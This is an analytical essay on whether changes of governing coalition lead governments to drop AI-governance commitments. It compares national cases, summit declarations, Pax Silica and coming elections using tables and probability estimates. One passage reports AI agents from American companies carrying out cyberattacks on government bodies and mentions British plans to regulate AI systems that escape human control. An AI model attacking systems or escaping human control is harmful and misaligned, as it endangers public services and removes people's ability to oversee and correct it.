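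The AI Basic Act also survived. Among other things, it requires companies to label some AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems. It took effect on schedule in January 2026, although Lee's government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The law's survival is weaker evidence than the institute's that commitments can outlast a change of coalition, because the incoming coalition had helped to write the law. Lee's party already held a majority in the National Assembly when the Assembly passed it by 260 votes to 1 in December 2024.

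Japan's change of prime minister from Shigeru Ishiba to Sanae Takaichi counts as a same-coalition turnover under the party rule, though the LDP had just lost Komeito's support. Ishiba's government passed an AI law in May 2025, and Takaichi's adopted the first national plan under it that December. The law was easy to keep because it promotes AI and has no fines. Japan also stayed in the network of institutes, which it had joined less than two months after Ishiba took office, before either leader could have changed course.

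Germany's governing coalition changed only mildly when Friedrich Merz became chancellor, since the Social Democrats stayed in government. Germany's main AI rules come from the European Union's AI Act, which a chancellor cannot repeal. In November 2025, Merz's government joined France in asking for a one-year delay to the Act's duties for high-risk systems. But Germany was already reluctant to regulate AI before Merz's coalition took office. In 2023, under Olaf Scholz, it joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

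### Sorting the cases

The table sorts individual promises, because one country can keep some and drop others. The rows show whether the coalition changed between the promise and its outcome.

| | Weakened or not renewed | Kept or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition change | United States: reporting duties for developers. Britain: summit declarations, in Paris. Germany (borderline): support for the EU's timetable | Britain: testing institute. South Korea: AI Basic Act and testing institute |
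| No coalition change | Canada: AI bill. Australia: mandatory guardrails. Britain: Labour's promised AI law | Canada: membership of the network. Japan (borderline): AI law and testing institute |

Coalition change was neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to weaken an AI commitment. At least one government weakened a commitment without a change of coalition (bottom left cell), and at least one had a change of coalition without weakening its commitment (top right cell). This holds even without the borderline cases.

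A change of coalition could still make a reversal more likely, even though some governments reverse without one and others don't reverse after one. To test this, we can count a country as having weakened its commitments if its government dropped, shelved or tried to postpone legal duties for AI developers. By that standard, three of the four countries with a coalition change weakened their commitments (the United States, Britain and Germany, but not South Korea), compared with two of the three countries without one (Canada and Australia, but not Japan).

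This small difference depends on how the borderline cases are classified. It reverses if Germany counts as having no coalition change, since the figures become two of three with a change and three of four without. It also reverses if Japan counts as having a change, with figures of three of five and two of two. Even a perfect pattern, in which all four countries with a coalition change weakened their commitments and the other three did not, would arise by chance one time in 35. With one exception in each group, a pattern at least that strong would arise by chance 13 times in 35.

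The type of promise predicts the outcomes better than a change of coalition does. Five of the seven governments retreated from legal duties for developers, whether or not their coalition had changed, but all seven countries kept taking part in the network of testing institutes, Germany through the EU. This comparison also covers only seven countries, and their governments influenced one another, but it does not depend on whether Merz's or Takaichi's coalition is counted as changed.

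### How long after a coalition change?

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement 221 days after Labour took office. A researcher counting reversals that follow a coalition change would include the refusal with an eight-month window but not with a six-month one. In yearly data, the coalition change falls in 2024 and the refusal in 2025, so the result would depend on whether the researcher looked for effects in the same year or the next.

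The summits allow a test with more countries. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 were among the 58 that signed in Paris. The six that did not sign in Paris were Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The next table applies the party rule to all 28 except Switzerland, whose presidency rotates every year among the governing parties. It counts the Netherlands as a coalition change, although the new prime minister was an independent and his predecessor's party stayed in government.

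| Time allowed before the Paris summit | Countries with a coalition change | Share of them that did not sign | Share of the others that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | United States, Ireland | 1 of 2 (50%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| 6 months | The same, and Indonesia | 1 of 3 (33%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| 15 months | The same, and Britain and the Netherlands | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |

In every row, countries with a coalition change were less likely to sign, but the numbers of countries are very small. If the six missing signatures were distributed at random among the 27 countries, the five in the last row would have at least two of them about 30 percent of the time. Some governments may also not have signed because they didn't take part in the summit, rather than because they refused.

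Allowing more time has a cost too, because governments sometimes reverse policies for unrelated reasons. If they do so at a steady rate of λ times a year, the probability of at least one reversal within t years of a coalition change is:

1 − exp(−λt)

Suppose a government weakens some AI commitment once every two years on average (λ = 0.5). Even if a coalition change has no effect, the probability that the government weakens at least one commitment after it is 22 percent within six months, 39 percent within a year and 63 percent within two years. A study that uses a long window therefore needs a comparison with countries that had no coalition change over the same period.

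### Does a new name count?

The results also depend on how researchers treat renaming. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names, within eight months of a coalition change. Canada and Japan, which had no coalition change, kept the word that year, but so did South Korea, which had one. If renaming counts as weakening a commitment, these cases are some of the best evidence for the coalition argument.

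However, the international network dropped the word from its name too. If that counted as weakening, all ten members, including Japan and Canada, would have the same outcome, and there would be no difference for coalition change to explain. Under Leeds and Savun's rule about main duties, the national institutes, like the network, are still the same commitments as before. That rule seems the better guide because the British institute kept testing models and gained earlier access to some of them. Other governments may still learn from a new name what a leader wants to emphasize.

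### Pressures on every government

Governments of all kinds were also competing for investment in AI, and after January 2025 they faced an American administration that opposed regulation. Geist (2025), a Canadian law professor, argued that Solomon faced a dilemma, since European-style rules might drive companies and capital to the United States, while the American approach might leave Canada without an effective answer to real harms. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told a House of Commons committee that British universities and businesses were "very constrained" to work with the United States.

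The effect of such pressures can be mistaken for the effect of a coalition change. Suppose they raised the risk from 20 to 60 percent that any government would shelve its planned duties for developers. Comparing Britain under Sunak with Britain under Labour would then suggest that the new coalition had raised the risk by 40 percentage points, even though it had made no difference. Comparing Britain with Canada over the same months would avoid this mistake, and both countries shelved their planned laws.

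American pressure does not fully explain Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, because Canada, Japan and South Korea also depend heavily on the United States for trade or defence, and all three signed. The choices of Starmer's government may have mattered as well, and perhaps so did its supporters' interests, although Labour had been elected on a promise of more AI regulation.

If the new American coalition did put pressure on other governments, the comparison between countries with and without a coalition change is also less reliable. Canada counts as a country without a change, but the change in the United States may have affected its policy, much as Spain's 2004 election affected Honduran troops in Iraq. This would make countries without a change look less steady than they would otherwise have been, so the comparison would understate any effect of coalition change.

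In the autumn of 2026, events pushed governments towards regulating AI instead. Breese describes reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", and the British government was considering using a cybersecurity bill to cover AI systems that escape human control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Canada joined a declaration on AI safety at about the same time, though Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) questioned how much the declaration could achieve.

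Carney had led Canada throughout, and Burnham's arrival explains little of the British shift. According to Khan, Burnham had needed persuading to appoint a cabinet minister for AI, and his tone changed greatly after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI tools.

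## What the finding predicts for coming changes of government

In September 2023 an interviewer asked Mattes whether American foreign policy would stay stable if a Republican won the 2024 election. She warned that scholars of international relations are not great at predictions, but she expected a good deal of continuity on China, because any president would face the same rival. She also expected continuity on trade, because the candidates would be competing for voters who largely agreed about it. She was less sure about Ukraine and said she would be "a bit worried" in its place, although a president who wanted to cut support would have to deal with Ukraine's strong supporters among Senate Republicans.

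The trade forecast was wrong, since Trump raised tariffs on almost every trading partner in 2025, including close allies. Mattes's results for trade in democracies had suggested the opposite of her forecast, but she relied instead on the overlap between the two candidates' voters. Blue-collar workers on both sides may well have wanted some protection from imports, but that did not determine how much a president would provide.

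She was roughly half right about China. The two countries remained rivals, and Trump kept many of the controls on advanced chips. But he raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 percent in April 2025, cut them sharply a month later, and said in December that Nvidia could sell China a chip that Biden's rules had blocked.

Her worry about Ukraine was justified. Trump suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week in March 2025, and Congress passed no large new aid package that year. But he also imposed sanctions on Russia's two biggest oil companies that October. Her forecast allowed for both outcomes, so it is hard to disprove.

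Forecasters often grade their predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Mattes gave no probabilities, but if she meant 80 percent for continuity on both trade and China, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on trade and, counting China generously as a success, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on China. Her average is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by saying 50 percent both times. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a theory, but they are a reason to state future forecasts more precisely.

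### How often to expect a coalition change

The UN voting data for 1946 to 2008 provide a base rate. Democracies had a coalition change in 346 of 2,731 state-years (12.7 percent) and nondemocracies in 197 of 4,169 (4.7 percent). If p is the yearly rate, the probability that at least one of n countries has a coalition change within t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

| | One country, one year | One country, five years | Ten countries, five years |
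|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 12.7% | 49% | 99.9% |
| Nondemocracies | 4.7% | 21% | 91% |

The formula wrongly assumes that every country has the same rate every year and that one change doesn't affect the likelihood of another. The United States will almost certainly have no coalition change before January 2029, because a vice president from the same party would replace Trump if he left early. Some democracies also change ruling parties much more often than others. If half had a yearly rate of 5 percent and half a rate of about 20 percent, the average five-year figure would fall from 49 to 45 percent. A recession can also bring down several governments at once, so a group of countries is more likely to have either no changes or many than the formula implies.

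The conclusion still holds for large groups despite these problems. In September 2026 the Dutch government published a call for mandatory testing of frontier AI models, backed by 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). If leaders' supporting coalitions in all 21 countries changed at the average rate for democracies, the chance of at least one change within a year would be 94 percent, and the expected number would be between two and three.

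Most coming changes of government may do no harm to international commitments. Suppose a coalition change doubles a democracy's chance of dropping a promise that year, from 4 percent to 8 percent. Because coalition changes are fairly rare, more than three quarters of dropped promises would fall in years without one, so a government that watched only for new coalitions would miss most broken promises.

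### The United States before January 2029

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Trump is still president and still relies on the same party, so there is no coalition change under the CHISOLS rule. The coalition argument predicts that the administration will keep wanting much the same things from other governments. The election did change the veto players, whose approval Trump needs for funding, new laws and treaties.

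The president should be about as likely to keep promises that depend on him alone as he would have been under a Republican Congress. If he accepted international oversight of AI in 2027 and officials on both sides credited the new majority, that would count against this prediction. If he changed his mind after a serious cyberattack, the case would be weak evidence either way.

The AI incident channel with China is probably the safest of his promises. A week before the White House announced it, Gregory Meeks and two colleagues led 26 House Democrats in calling for AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). If leading members of both parties want the channel, it should survive a Democratic victory in 2028. If a Democratic president closed it within a year, without a new dispute with China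 to explain the decision, that would be evidence against the idea that shared support protects a promise.

### Pax Silica after Trump

Trump's successor takes office on 20 January 2029. A Republican would keep the same supporting coalition, while a Democrat would rely on a different one. The difference matters most for agreements that the present administration has made.

The largest is Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. The State Department's Jacob Helberg signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). By summer 2026 it had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean defends the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but notes that critics call it non-binding and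 unfocused and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

At the June 2026 Pax Silica summit, 35 governments also signed a statement on "AI Opportunity". They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They agreed to explore exporting AI technology together and to widen access to computing power, as Middle East AI News reports in *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). In November, ten Pax Silica partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology.

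A Democratic president could abandon all of these without asking Congress. The work on supply chains will probably still survive in some form, because both parties want to depend less on China. The AI Opportunity statement is more likely to be dropped, because the parties disagree about its preference for light regulation. The Clean Network, a campaign that Trump's first administration launched in 2020 to keep Chinese suppliers out of telecommunications, is a partial precedent. Biden's administration dropped the name but kept restrictions on Huawei, the main target.

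Two outcomes would count against this prediction. If a Democratic president left Pax Silica by the end of 2030 without a similar replacement, shared interests would have protected the commitment less than expected. If the same president renewed the AI Opportunity statement without changing its language on regulation, the change in the president's supporting coalition would have mattered less than expected.

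If a Republican succeeds Trump, both should continue about as they would in an ordinary year. An early decision to abandon either would be evidence that a change of leader matters even when the supporting coalition stays the same. It could also mean that the successor relied more than Trump did on Republicans who distrust the AI industry, which the party rule would not count as a change of coalition.

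Other governments may have to decide how far to rely on Pax Silica before they know who will win the next American presidential election. A country that turns down Chinese investment in early 2027 to satisfy Washington loses the money at once and can count on only about two more years of the present administration in return. In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a draft letter, reported that August, in which the United States told the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement to choose sides. The letter was meant to stop countries from joining both Pax Silica and China's rival framework, as Kazakhstan had done, though joining both is a sensible way to insure against the election.

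These governments cannot use the measure to predict which way American policy would move. In the Philippines, Duterte's arrival in 2016 and Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s in 2022 would both be coalition changes under the party rule, but Duterte turned towards China and Marcos took a more confrontational line against it. A Democratic victory in 2028 could disappoint governments that signed the AI Opportunity statement for its light regulation and please those that asked for mandatory testing in September 2026. Australia and Singapore backed the September call and signed the San Francisco declaration, so they could both gain and lose from a Democratic victory.

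### France in 2027

Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again in the spring 2027 presidential election. His successor will inherit the Paris call on AI safety, which France signed on 9 November 2026 with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and support independent evaluation by outside experts.

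Under the party rule, any successor to Macron from outside his party, Renaissance, would count as a coalition change. A victory for the far-right National Rally would clearly be one. A victory for Édouard Philippe, Macron's first prime minister, would also be coded as a change because he founded his own party, even though many of Macron's voters would probably support him. Philippe succeeding Macron would resemble Scholz succeeding Merkel, so a forecaster should expect less change from him than from the National Rally.

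Whoever wins, France will probably stay in the network of testing institutes and under the EU's AI Act, which a French president cannot repeal. The promise to publish test results is more likely to be dropped, because a president can let it lapse. French industry may not push for that, though, since the AI developer Mistral itself signed the call.

If a National Rally president took France out of the network by the end of 2028, that would count against democratic dampening. If the same president published the promised results on time, the Paris call would have been less exposed to a change of government than its legal form suggests. Campaign rhetoric alone is poor evidence for either outcome. When Giorgia Meloni became Italy's prime minister in 2022, many people expected her to move the country away from the EU and reduce its support for Ukraine, but a year later Mattes saw policies very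 similar to her predecessor's.

### Britain's next prime minister

Britain's next general election is due by August 2029. Another Labour leader could replace Burnham before then, as Burnham replaced Starmer. The new leader would have the same supporting coalition, so the coalition argument predicts that Britain would keep the testing institute and continue to seek the Manchester Compact. If the new leader dropped either within a year, that would be weak evidence that leaders matter more than their coalitions.

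The outcome of the election is very uncertain. YouGov's *Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026* (2026) puts Labour on 25 percent, the Conservatives and Reform UK on 22 percent each, the Liberal Democrats on 12 and the Greens on 10. On those figures, a government might well need more than one party. If Labour kept the premiership but came to depend on the Liberal Democrats, CHISOLS would record no change, although the new partner could block policies or demand others.

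The institute should survive a Conservative or Reform government, partly because it already survived one change of party and its staff do useful work. Burnham's government has also given it more to do. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the latest budget added £500 million for cyber defences, protecting public services and testing frontier models. The Manchester Compact would be more vulnerable if it turned out to be only a political commitment.

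A single case can count against dampening without refuting it. Suppose a new governing party has a 5 percent chance of closing the institute within two years if dampening works, and a 20 percent chance if it does not. A closure would divide the odds in favour of dampening by four. The institute's survival would raise them by only about a fifth (0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19), because survival is likely either way.

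### China and the problem of coding

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and has no publicly designated successor. In July 2026 he launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which positioned Chinese AI as an alternative to American technology, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). The evidence that coalition change has an effect is strongest for nondemocracies such as China, so the finding should be most useful here, but its prediction depends on how coders classify the regime.

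| Classification of China's regime | Xi's chosen heir takes over | The party installs someone he did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Single-party | No coalition change | No coalition change |
| Personalist | No coalition change | Coalition change |

If the personalist rule applies, an undesignated successor should shift foreign policy noticeably more than it shifts in a typical year, as new coalitions in nondemocracies did in the UN votes. If the single-party rule applies, the same successor should shift it little more than usual.

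The case for classifying China as a single-party regime is stronger for now. The Communist Party governed the country for more than sixty years before Xi and would probably choose his successor. But Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has removed many senior generals, so more officials may owe their positions to him personally than to the party.

A researcher has to choose the classification before the succession. Otherwise, the researcher could claim success in either case, by calling the regime personalist if the new leader downgraded the AI organization and closed the incident channel with the United States, or single-party if both survived. If the researcher chose the single-party rule in advance, a successor who quickly dropped both would count against the prediction. Deng Xiaoping's rise to power is a reason for caution, because it also counted as no change under that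 rule, yet he transformed Chinese policy.

### What negotiators could do about it

Governments can ask for commitments that give a partner's next leader less reason or less freedom to leave. Ratification and statutes bring in more veto players, although there is little evidence that a treaty's legal form protects it from new coalitions. How much a statute helps also depends on the country. In the United States, a president who wants to repeal a law needs the support of both houses of Congress. A British prime minister with a solid majority can usually get a repeal through Parliament, so a statute there would slow down a hostile successor but might not stop one.

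Support across parties is probably worth more than either, because it affects what the next leader wants. A negotiator can check for it before signing, for example by asking whether opposition leaders have endorsed the text or whether their party voted for the law behind it. South Korea's AI Basic Act had this kind of support, so the incoming government in 2025 had little reason to fight it. Winning such support can mean removing whatever one party dislikes, which may leave a text that requires very little.

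These commitments are also harder to reach. Suppose two governments have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on a political commitment and a 30 percent chance of completing a treaty. Suppose also that a coalition change would end the political commitment half the time and the treaty one time in ten. With a 49 percent chance of a coalition change in one of the countries within five years, and ignoring every other risk, the probability that each exists at the end is:

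- political commitment: 0.9 × (1 − 0.49 × 0.5) ≈ 0.68
- treaty: 0.3 × (1 − 0.49 × 0.1) ≈ 0.29

The treaty would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much as the political commitment to justify holding out for it. A treaty that creates a duty to let inspectors test dangerous models might be worth that much, but one that provides for an exchange of testing methods almost certainly would not.

Governments can also make a political commitment first and add law later. Britain is doing this by putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 agrees on a compact in 2027, Burnham's government will have less than two years to pass a law to support it before the next election is due.
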